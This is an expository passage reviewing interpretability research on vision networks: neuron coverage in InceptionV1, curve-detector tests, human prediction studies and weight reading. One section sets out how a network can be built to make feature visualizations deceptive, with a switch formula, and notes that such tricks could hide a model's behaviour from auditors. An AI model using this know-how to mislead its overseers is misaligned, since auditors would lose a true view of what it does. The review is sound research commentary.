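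The survey is mainly evidence of how many neurons can be explained, and it covers only about a tenth of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons. Every neuron in that tenth was sorted into a group, but some ended up in leftover groups and are not understood. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a talk at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2020, gives the share explained in early vision as about 80%. If "early vision" means the same five layers, about 845 neurons are explained and some 210 are not.

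Coverage also depends on treating the neuron as the unit to label. Researchers who later applied sparse autoencoders to these layers found curve features that were missing from the well-studied family of curve neurons. They also found that some neurons nobody had been able to interpret contributed to interpretable features. A complete list of neurons could therefore still omit features, and an unlabelled neuron may do something understandable in combination with others.

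Fit can be low even when the label is right. If a "line" neuron also responds to partial curves, the label doesn't predict some of its activity. The survey doesn't measure fit, which would require using the label to predict the neuron's activations across many images, including weak activations, and comparing the predictions with the real values.

The choice of images matters too. According to *Curve Detectors*, these neurons fire at about 10% of image positions. Network Dissection uses only the strongest 0.5% of activations, so it would ignore about 95% of the positions where such a neuron is active.

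Explained behaviour is the most demanding of the three. In a 2019 comment on evhub's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Gabriel Goh, one of the six researchers behind the survey, proposed a standard under which an interpretable version of a network should be able to replace the original with no effect on its final accuracy. Researchers could round the weights and remove any that made no difference to accuracy, but an approximation that merely resembled the network would not be enough.

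High coverage doesn't guarantee progress towards that standard, because a modest share of unexplained neurons can leave gaps in a large share of the circuits. Suppose 80% of the neurons in a layer have correct labels, and a neuron in the next layer depends on ten of them, chosen at random. The chance that all ten have correct labels is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real connections aren't random, and a few strong inputs often matter most, so the actual figure could be much higher.

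In Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, someone who understood only the 20 units that mattered most for ski resorts, about 4% of their layer, could explain a good deal about that class.

### What the team said about its progress

In November 2019, evhub reported Olah's view that a network could be translated into code that people can understand, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, if researchers were willing to inspect every neuron. Olah replied that the post described his views pretty accurately. This was a prediction about what enough work could achieve, and Goh said in the same discussion that the team was making progress on a vision model.

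In March 2020, Olah and colleagues claimed that the typical neuron or direction is understandable, but also wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model". These statements are compatible because a neuron can be understandable before anyone has understood it. They added that polysemantic neurons severely limited their ability to reason about networks. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that connection has to represent 25 relationships.

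In the CVPR slides, Olah said the team understood roughly 3,000 of about 10,000 neurons "quite well". About 845 of those 3,000 are in the five early layers that the survey describes, which leaves about 2,150 understood neurons among the remaining 8,900, or 24%. Coverage therefore seems to have been far lower in the deeper layers.

The slides don't show how many of the other 7,000 neurons the team had studied without success and how many it hadn't yet studied. That makes the 30% figure hard to use as evidence for or against the claim about the typical neuron. The claim could still hold if most of the remainder hadn't been studied, but it would be doubtful, at least for single neurons, if the team had seriously studied most of them and failed to understand them. The team did not expect to understand every neuron, and *Curve Detectors* states outright that some are not meaningful.

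Olah is much more cautious in the slides about how much behaviour has been explained. He wrote that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and proposed fully understanding a single one as a challenge for the field. Olah and colleagues had similarly acknowledged that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about a model's overall behaviour, but they hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break the larger statements down into smaller ones.

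Olah made the same distinction in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Olah said researchers could understand a few neurons and their connections almost completely, but these were a small fraction of the model. The largest circuit anyone on the team had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions.

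People already disagreed about whether the approach could scale to that size. In a later review of evhub's post, Daniel Filan wrote that the circuits work revealed something about the inside of a network, but that it involved inspecting all the weights and neurons by hand, which Filan did not expect to scale. Olah told 80,000 Hours that this was a reasonable concern and the main downside of circuits. Olah hoped that recurring patterns would reduce the work, since a family of neurons that differ only in their angle needs one explanation instead of a dozen. People might also be willing to put a lot of labour into checking a network if the stakes were high enough.

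Those savings depend on the families being what they appear to be. In the survey, the team asks whether the curve detectors really detect curves, which kinds of curve make them fire, and how they behave in unusual cases. The team chose this family for its first detailed study partly because artificial curves are easy to generate, and partly because curves are only a modest step beyond edges, which most researchers already agreed such networks detect.

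## Testing ten curve-detecting neurons by their responses

The curve-detector family has ten neurons in the layer mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, in a different orientation. One might fire for the top of an arch and another for the bottom of a bowl. The team excluded neurons that use curves to detect something larger, such as a circle or a spiral. Nick Cammarata, one of the six researchers, did much of the work. Distill published the results in 2020 as the first of three planned articles on the family.

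### Seven kinds of evidence and four claims

In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Four depend only on how the neurons respond to images, and three require interpreting the weights.

| Evidence | What it should show if the neurons detect curves | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimized to excite a neuron contain curves | Responses |
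| Dataset examples | Photographs that strongly excite a neuron contain curves at the expected orientation | Responses |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite a neuron near the expected orientation, whatever the background | Responses |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one neuron gradually stops firing and the next one starts | Responses |
| Feature implementation | The incoming weights form an algorithm for detecting curves | Weights |
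| Feature use | Later neurons use the curve neurons to detect things that have curves | Weights |
| Handwritten circuits | Weights that a person sets by hand produce similar neurons | Weights |

Feature visualization uses the weights to calculate how each pixel affects the activation, but researchers can use it without understanding the weights. The 2020 article concentrated on responses. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later studied the weights in *Curve Circuits* and built curve neurons by hand that approximated the originals on drawn curves.

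None of the seven methods is specific to curves, and neuroscientists had long used dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves to study animal vision.

It is fairly easy to show that a photograph contains a curve whenever one of these neurons fires strongly. The team thought that people who disagreed about whether the neurons "detect curves" often had other claims in mind, and it set out four:

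- **Causality:** the curve itself makes the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- **Generality:** the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, across a wide range of radii and regardless of colour, brightness or texture.
- **Purity:** the neuron has no meaningful second function, so it isn't polysemantic.
- **Family:** the neurons collectively cover all orientations.

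### Images optimized to excite the neurons

Feature visualization produced curves for every neuron in the family. The team then added a diversity term, which penalizes similar images and had revealed the unrelated triggers of mixed4e:55. *Feature Visualization* warns that this penalty can also introduce unrelated objects, such as eyes, but the visualizations still showed curves.

This supports causality, because the optimizer adds only what raises the activation. It is weaker evidence for purity, since a neuron could respond strongly to curves and weakly to something else that never appears in the optimized images.

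Later work gives another reason not to rely on these images alone. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from optimized images and switches the final neurons' behaviour accordingly. Visualizations of those neurons then showed the wrong classes, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found that, through the first two thirds of the unmodified network's layers, activations for an optimized image of a class differed from those for photographs of that class about as much as from those for photographs of other classes. They recommend feature visualization for exploring hypotheses but not for confirming them.

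They ran these tests on neurons in the last layer, each of which stands for one class. The curve detectors are in mixed3b, much closer to the pixels, so the result may not apply to them.

### More than 800 photographs, labelled by hand

The team therefore turned to real photographs, and concentrated on one neuron, mixed3b:379, because some of the work was slow and manual. Before the ReLU, this neuron's weighted sum averages about −200 across the dataset. The neuron fires when the sum is positive, which happens in only 11% of cases, and higher activations are exponentially rarer.

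The researchers sampled photographs from the whole range, including negative sums. The highest activations came from curves like the one in the feature visualization. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat, slightly misaligned or otherwise imperfect. Sums near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation.

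Many of the photographs that excited the neuron most were of clocks, so it could in principle have been a clock detector. To find out which part of a photograph was responsible, the team used attribution, which divides the neuron's weighted sum into the contributions of individual neurons in mixed3a:

```
contribution = activation of the mixed3a neuron × its weight to mixed3b:379
```

They then generated an image that would excite the mixed3a neurons in proportion to the absolute value of these contributions. The results showed curves. Attribution uses one layer of weights, so this isn't purely a test of responses.

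Cammarata also sorted over 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each activation range of 100 units, so that rare strong activations were well represented. There were four labels:

- "curve", for a curve close to the preferred orientation that crosses most of the image;
- "imperfect curve", for a similar curve with at least one significant defect;
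- "opposing curve", for a curve more than 45 degrees off;
- "unrelated", for an image without a curve.

The labels matched the activations well, but many photographs that excited the neuron had neither of the first two labels. When the team applied attribution to these photographs, it often found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was there. The team suggested that the neuron was better than a person at detecting curves in such cases.

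That is plausible, but attribution can't establish it independently. Some of the mixed3a neurons feeding into mixed3b:379 are themselves curve detectors, so an image generated from their contributions will tend to contain curves whenever they fire. The image shows that curve-detecting inputs drove the activation, but not whether those inputs were responding to actual curves in the photograph.

### How much do weak activations matter?

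The hand-labelled sample overrepresents strong activations. When the team weighted it to match how often each activation level occurs in ImageNet, strong activations became too rare to see on the chart. After this weighting, the neuron responded weakly or not at all to most of the images that counted as curves.

This looks bad for a curve detector. The problem is usually measured with a precision-recall curve, which plots precision, the share of the neuron's detections that are really curves, against recall, the share of all curves that it detects. The team didn't provide a precision-recall curve because recall would depend mostly on the many cases in which the neuron barely fires, where a few labelling errors have a huge effect.

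Suppose that, out of a million image positions, the neuron fires strongly at 2,000, all of them curves, and is silent at 890,000. Someone labels 100 of the silent positions and mistakes one for a curve. Each label represents 8,900 silent positions, so the mistake adds 8,900 curves that the neuron apparently missed. If there are no other curves, estimated recall falls from 100% to 2,000 / 10,900, or 18%.

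The calculation is the same if the label is correct, but then the neuron really does miss many curves. The team attributed the pattern at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, but didn't estimate how much these explain.

As an alternative, the researchers measured contribution to expected value, which multiplies each activation by how often it occurs. The next layer multiplies activations by weights, so an activation of 200 has four times the effect of an activation of 50 through the same connection. The numbers in this example are invented:

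| Activation | Share of positions | Contribution (activation × share) | Share with a curve or imperfect curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0 | not needed |
| 50 | 9% | 4.5 | 10% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 3.6 | 70% |
| 600 | 0.2% | 1.2 | 100% |

The contributions sum to 9.3, the neuron's average activation. Curves account for 0.45 + 2.52 + 1.2 = 4.17 of that, or 45%, although they make up only 21% of the positions where the neuron fires.

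For mixed3b:379, the real figure was 55% for curves and imperfect curves together. The team considered this conservative because some later operations keep only the highest activation in a region, which makes strong activations even more important. The team attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

A figure of 55% fits the idea that the neuron mainly detects curves, but leaves a lot of room for doubt about whether it responds only to them. The argument that the remainder isn't a second function depends largely on the attribution images. Olah and colleagues claimed only that, on the evidence as a whole, any other triggers must be rare or cause weaker activations.

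### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To test whether the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same feature, the team took photographs that excited one of them, rotated the photographs and recorded the activations of all ten. Each neuron's response peaked around its preferred orientation, and as it faded, the neighbouring neuron's response rose.

Researchers can't freely vary the curves in photographs, and ImageNet doesn't record their angle or radius. The team therefore drew its own curves and varied both properties systematically. Some of these simple drawings raised a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. This is far outside the neuron's normal range, although it can't be converted into a probability in the usual way because activations don't follow a bell curve. The drawings contain no clocks, wheels or bowls, so they are good evidence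 that curves alone are enough to excite the neurons.

The drawings that activated the neurons most strongly matched the orientation and curvature in the feature visualizations, but the neurons responded to a wide range of radii. They also responded to a broader range of orientations when the curve was tighter, which makes sense because a tight arc turns through more directions than a shallow one, and a full circle contains every orientation. Colouring the curves or filling in the shapes made little difference, as the generality claim predicts.

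The neurons tolerate a wide range of curve radii, so perhaps they respond to any shape with lines in roughly the right places, not just curves. They also respond somewhat to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, and a straight edge is effectively a curve with an infinite radius.

The researchers couldn't draw every possible shape, so they tested angles, each made of two straight lines that meet at a corner. A neuron responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve at some point, and responded most when both did, which is when the angle looks most like that curve. When the researchers rounded off the corner in stages, the maximum activation rose at each stage. The neurons therefore respond to angles as poor approximations of a curve, and respond more strongly to smooth curves than to straight lines in the right directions.

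*Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* reports a related distinction in recordings from awake macaques, where some neurons responded selectively to curves and others to corners. The two groups differed mainly in the smoothness of the shapes they responded to most strongly.

### Curve neurons in neighbouring layers

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers. The team compared them by plotting each neuron's activation by orientation around a circle, with distance from the centre representing the activation. This makes it easy to see a whole family of neurons at once.

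In conv2d2, some neurons respond to several small curves nested inside one another, and others to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. Both kinds also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. The team called these extra responses "echoes". The curve neurons in mixed3a still have these echoes, but those in mixed3b don't.

By mixed4a, the label "curve detector" becomes questionable. The plot for mixed4a:406 suggests a neuron that detects upward-facing curves but also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. In dataset examples, the neuron responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team thought it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

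### Fragility, combing and gaps

The drawn curves also showed that the neurons were overly sensitive to small changes. Plots of activation against angle and radius had thin streaks running through the region where a neuron responded. Barely visible changes in a curve moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team had varied only two properties and expected to find worse cases by altering individual pixels, since there are far more ways to do that. It saw similar fragility as early as the edge detectors of conv2d1.

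This complicates the claim of generality, because the neurons respond to many different curves but inconsistently to nearly identical ones. The team hoped that studying such a small, well-understood circuit might help explain adversarial examples across the whole network.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a possible cause. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. The features then interfere slightly with one another, and an attacker can make many small interferences add up. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis also found indirect evidence that such training reduces superposition in a real image classifier, ResNet18.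 They didn't test curve detectors, so it is uncertain whether superposition explains the streaks.

The neurons also respond more strongly when small lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The team called this preference "combing" and found it in several other networks, including ones that learned to recognise places. It offered several explanations without favouring one:

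- Many curves in photographs have such lines, including wheels with spokes and clock faces with minute marks.
- The network may also use curve detectors to help detect fur.
- Perpendicular lines may increase the contrast between a curve and its surroundings.
- Combing may be a side effect of a convenient way to build the detectors from earlier neurons.

Line detectors show the same preference, which makes an explanation specific to wheels and clocks less convincing. Combing also produced unwanted perpendicular lines along the edges when the team used the curve neurons to trace outlines in photographs. The researchers expected conventional tracing algorithms to do better anyway.

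The ten neurons also don't cover all orientations evenly. The circular plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. This is partly because the layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond at two very different orientations and help to fill the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later found more curve features in some of the gaps by looking at combinations of neurons.

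A different team has since reproduced the circular plots in a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve features in the second layer that each respond to a particular angle and together cover the full range. These features are directions extracted by a sparse autoencoder rather than single neurons.

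The InceptionV1 researchers planned to compare models in a third article on the family, but Distill's index of the series doesn't list one.

### Months of work on ten neurons

The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. Even at one month per ten neurons, studying InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons would take more than 80 years.

The researchers answered that most of this work wasn't necessary for a basic understanding. They had understood the essentials of the curve neurons at first glance, and said they usually could with other families too. An online tool, OpenAI Microscope, could show a neuron's feature visualization and dataset examples within seconds, and they considered the two together strong evidence of what a neuron does.

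Months of testing confirmed the first impression of these ten neurons. For mixed4a:406, looking at photographs was more informative than plotting responses to curves. But a quick look would probably not have revealed the gaps between orientations, or that a barely visible change to a curve can move an activation by several standard deviations.

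## Asking people to predict what a unit responds to

The researchers who labelled neurons in the survey of InceptionV1's early layers also argued that such neurons are understandable, and they produced most of the evidence about curve detectors. In 2020 a group centred on the University of Tübingen began testing whether other people could learn enough from the usual images to predict a unit's response. The group used methods from psychophysics, the part of psychology that measures how people respond to controlled images or sounds.

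### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict what activates units in InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly on the other. These were either ImageNet photographs or feature visualizations. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and participants had to pick the one that strongly activates the unit. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

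In the main experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with feature visualizations. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy with a single strongly activating reference image was 73% for photographs and 65% for feature visualizations. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than lay people.

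Sceptics had suspected that publications show only unusually clear units. Borowski and colleagues therefore compared randomly drawn units with units chosen for their clarity, mostly by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, though a large one seems unlikely.

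In these experiments, a unit's activation is averaged over all positions in the image. A texture that fills a photograph raises this average more than one small curve in a corner does, so the scores may be less informative about units that respond at a single spot.

### Covering part of a photograph

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had recommended feature visualization because it separates what makes a neuron fire from what merely appears alongside the cause. Choosing between two photographs doesn't test this distinction, because a participant could pick the right photograph of a dog by looking for the lawn, even if the unit detects fur.

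In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) instead asked people to predict how changing an image would affect a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain 90×90-pixel square over a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

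The experiment involved 323 people recruited online. They were right about 67% of the time with feature visualizations and 66% to 67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except at the most important patch. Without references they still scored 60%, probably because units often respond to the main object in a picture. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives about 63%. Two of the researchers did the whole test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the recruits, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

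The feature visualizations helped a little, but no more than photographs. The optimizer may well isolate what activates a unit without people being able to recognise it in the resulting picture. The test could also understate what people had learned, since a large square can cover both a dog's ears and its fur. Participants tended to do better when the unit's activation differed more between the two copies.

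### How a feature visualization can mislead

Feature visualizations can also show something to which a unit doesn't respond in photographs. The altered version of InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*, whose final neurons produced pictures of the wrong classes, is an extreme case. Geirhos and colleagues built each deceptive unit from a few simple parts. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. A small classifier, E, outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that occur during optimization. Three more units combine these signals:

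```
B = ReLU( D − k × E )
C = ReLU( F − k × (1 − E) )
A = B + C
```

Here k is larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F, which means A responds to feathers. Optimization starts from noise, for which E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Each step then makes the image look more like a donut, so the visualization of A shows a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues did something similar without a classifier. They gave one layer of a ResNet-50 extra filters that are inactive on photographs but respond to the unusually strong activations that optimization produces. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change. A company could use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from an outside auditor who relied on the visualizations. An auditor who also traced the connections into unit A could find the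 donut unit and the switch.

Even if nobody has tampered with the network, feature visualization at best finds the inputs at which a unit's activation is highest and lowest, and these don't determine how the unit responds to the inputs in between. For example, suppose a unit's input is a single number between 0 and 1, and its activation rises from 0 to 1 as the input does. The activation could stay near 0 until the input reaches 0.9, or it could climb almost to 1 by 0.1. The extremes are the same in both cases, but at an input of 0.5 the activation is near 0 in the first case and near 1 in the second.

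Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this for neural networks. For any rule that predicts activations from the extremes, there is a network with those same extremes on which the rule's largest error is at least as large as that of always guessing the midpoint. Exact prediction is guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input. Trained networks may be much more predictable than this worst case. The same reasoning applies to the few photographs that activate a unit most. To learn how the unit responds between the extremes, researchers need other evidence, such as moderately activating images or the weights.

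Newer methods try to keep the optimized image closer to real ones. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until activations in earlier layers are distributed roughly as they are for photographs that excite the unit, rather than maximizing the unit's activation. Photographs that excite a unit for bird beaks may also contain grass, so the method gives more weight to the earlier activations that contribute to the unit's response. In a user study, people found the results more understandable than those of older methods. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that four people and two AI models also preferred its method to two earlier ones. But the donut example shows that a clear picture can still be a poor guide to what a unit does.

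### Nine networks and 767 units

All of the human experiments so far had used one network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues used the two-choice task to compare it with newer networks. They had reasons to expect the newer ones to be easier to interpret, since a network with more units has less need to represent several features with one unit, and networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's.

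They chose nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained only on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs, while others had also trained on 400 million images with captions. One was trained to resist adversarial examples. The researchers drew 767 units at random and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. About 76,000 responses passed their quality checks, leaving answers from 30 people for each unit.

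With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, but people did somewhat worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, and more accurate networks were no easier to interpret. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tried both. They left out visualizations for the transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them. Training a ResNet-50 against adversarial examples made its visualizations noticeably more helpful, but photographs still helped more.

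### Less extreme photographs

The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task. The strongly activating reference images came from the 180 training photographs that activated a unit most, and the correct answers came from the next 20. These 200 photographs are about one in 6,000 of ImageNet's training images.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks, a ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images. They kept the same kind of references but took the new photographs from less extreme parts of the ranking. In the "medium" version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so about 12,000 others excited the unit more. The "hard" and "very hard" versions used the 95th and 85th percentiles.

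Accuracy with feature visualizations fell almost to chance in the medium version. The researchers left them out of the hard version because accuracy had already been fairly low in the easy one. With photographs as references, accuracy also dropped sharply in the medium version and fell further in the hard one. Units that people found easy in the original test didn't reliably remain easy.

One objection is that a unit may respond to one thing at its highest activations and to another at moderate ones. The reference images would then mislead people on the harder questions. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the distribution of activations has a single hump with a smooth tail and no separate peak at the top. This doesn't rule out the objection, because a unit's responses to cats and to cars could overlap and still form one smooth hump.

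Scores may also have dropped because some participants had the right idea about a unit but missed the feature in the picture. Weak activations of the curve detector mixed3b:379 often came from faint or misaligned curves, which Cammarata had trouble seeing even after labelling hundreds of photographs. The lower scores still show that people could predict much less of a unit's behaviour than the 80% suggests.

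### Right answers for the wrong reason

Someone can score perfectly on the easy version and still be wrong about what a unit detects. For example, a person who thought the curve detector mixed3b:379 was a clock detector would do well whenever the new photograph showed a clock, and would never find out that the unit responds to a bare curve.

Polysemantic units can also score well. Someone who saw cats, foxes and cars among the references for mixed4e:55 could correctly choose a new photograph of a car without being able to say what the unit detects.

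Low scores are also ambiguous. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes features align with single units. If a network spreads a feature over several units, each unit may look confusing on its own even though the feature is easy to understand. They argue that the assumption can't be entirely wrong, since people do better than chance.

### Scoring 70 million units without people

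Testing 767 units cost about $12,000, which makes it impractical to test whole networks this way. Klindt and colleagues had tried to replace the participants with an automatic measure of image similarity, but it matched human choices well only for a ResNet-50's earlier layers. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, a newer measure tuned to human judgements of similarity. For each of the two new photographs, they calculated

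```
preference = average similarity to the strongly activating references
             − average similarity to the weakly activating references
```

and then estimated the chance of a right answer as

```
p = σ( α × ( preference of the right photograph
             − preference of the wrong one ) )
```

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α controls how quickly that probability changes. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

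The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that random variation in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. They then used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and tested 236 new participants on them. The predicted average accuracy was 0.99 for the easiest units in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the hardest. People's actual accuracy was close to these predictions. Even GoogLeNet therefore contains units that people can barely interpret in this way.

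The automatic score succeeds even though it only compares pictures and uses no hypothesis about what the unit detects. People may also solve much of the task this way, by choosing the photograph that looks most like the references.

The method was applied to over 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks came from how many nearly uninterpretable units they had.

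A unit may score highly partly because it responds to something simple. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and scored it after every pass through the data. Its average score was above chance before training, peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass, and then fell as the network became more accurate. They suggest that units first learn easily recognised properties, such as colours, and later more complex ones.

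Most early results in the circuits work come from GoogLeNet, the top-ranked network, and the usual settings for feature visualization were also tuned on it. Researchers who formed their expectations there may have been too optimistic about other networks. The gap is moderate, however, and the scores cover only single units, so they don't show whether GoogLeNet's circuits are also easier to understand.

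### A corrected baseline and new tests in 2026

More recent work casts doubt on the exact rankings. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected that people could pass the two-choice task by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they reran it on two of the nine networks, replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking. These reveal little about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references.

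In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 above its own, which reverses their order. Subtracting the baselines is a rough correction, because someone who recognises the feature doesn't need elimination. But it shows that differences of a few points between networks mean little. Colin and colleagues didn't run this control on GoogLeNet, so nobody knows how much elimination contributes to its lead. The automatic score may have the same problem, since its formula also rewards similarity to the weakly activating references.

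Colin and colleagues designed a test without a wrong alternative, so participants could not answer by elimination. Each participant studied a feature visualization, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature occurs in them, then clicked where the feature should appear in a new photograph. A click scores 50 at a spot with average activation and 100 at the spot with the strongest activation.

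They tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, had found that tests on neurons can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others. The new study compared six vision transformers. It analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people across this test and another described below.

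| Network | Training data | Median score for location |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled images | 80.3 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | unlabelled images | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | unlabelled images | 71.0 |

The four networks trained without class labels, all general-purpose "foundation models", scored below ViT-B, the network of the same size trained on labelled images. In a further test, participants described features in their own words. The networks ranked similarly by how well the descriptions fitted the images and by how much participants agreed with one another.

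Features that occurred in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand. The clicking test may favour such features by design, but the written descriptions showed the same pattern. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and interpretability, and concluded that the two are largely independent, but six networks provide only weak evidence for this. Their correlation for the clicking test was −0.48, close to the −0.5 that the automatic score gave for 835 networks. Such comparisons are still rare. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that researchers have put almost all their effort into building and comparing methods, and little into measuring whether models are becoming easier to interpret.

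Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 ranked last for both location and agreement between descriptions. This is a problem for studies that only ask people whether a feature seems interpretable, such as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, in which 16 students answered "yes", "maybe" or "no".

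## Why and how to read the weights between hidden layers

Labels, ablations, feature visualizations and prediction tests show how a network behaves on particular images, but its weights are the same for every image. This is a major reason to read the weights between hidden layers, which lie between the pixels and the final answer. Olah and colleagues developed several techniques for this and found that many weights make sense once someone has identified the neurons they connect. Later work on language models has shown that a large weight can be meaningless.

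### The network as a compiled program

*Visualizing Weights* compares a neural network to a compiled program, and its weights to the program's instructions, which a computer can run but which come without readable source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah extends the comparison by likening activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs, and neurons to variables. An instruction such as `y = x + 5` means little if we don't know what x and y stand for, and the same is true of a weight if we don't know what the two neurons it connects represent.

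The comparison matters because nobody can test a network on every possible input. A colour image of 224×224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Most of these images are noise, but Olah, who once favoured studying only how the network behaves on natural images, argues that these also vary in too many ways, since any object could appear in a photograph from any side. Programmers can understand software without trying every input because the code is a much shorter description of what it does. The weights are also a finite description, although Olah expects reading them to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

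Weights also make precise tests possible. The simplified black-and-white detector described earlier has a bias of 3 and weights of −1 from detectors for red, yellow and blue. If a purely red image gives the red detector an activation of 4, the neuron outputs 0. Someone who understands this circuit can predict that, after the weight from the red detector is set to zero, the neuron will output 3 on the same image and respond to yellow and blue as before. If this prediction fails, their explanation of the circuit is wrong. Ablating the whole red detector would be less specific, because it would also affect every other neuron that uses red. Olah and colleagues point out that, for small enough circuits, such predictions are a matter of mathematical reasoning.

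Researchers still make this argument. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) object to methods that replace parts of a network with simpler functions fitted to its activations. Because these functions have a different form from the network, it is hard to know which weights to edit or how the network will behave on different data. Braun and colleagues instead split the weights of a small language model into simple components and used them to change how the model predicts emoticons.

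### Doubts about the approach

Evan Hubinger shared the essay by Olah and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and several readers raised objections.

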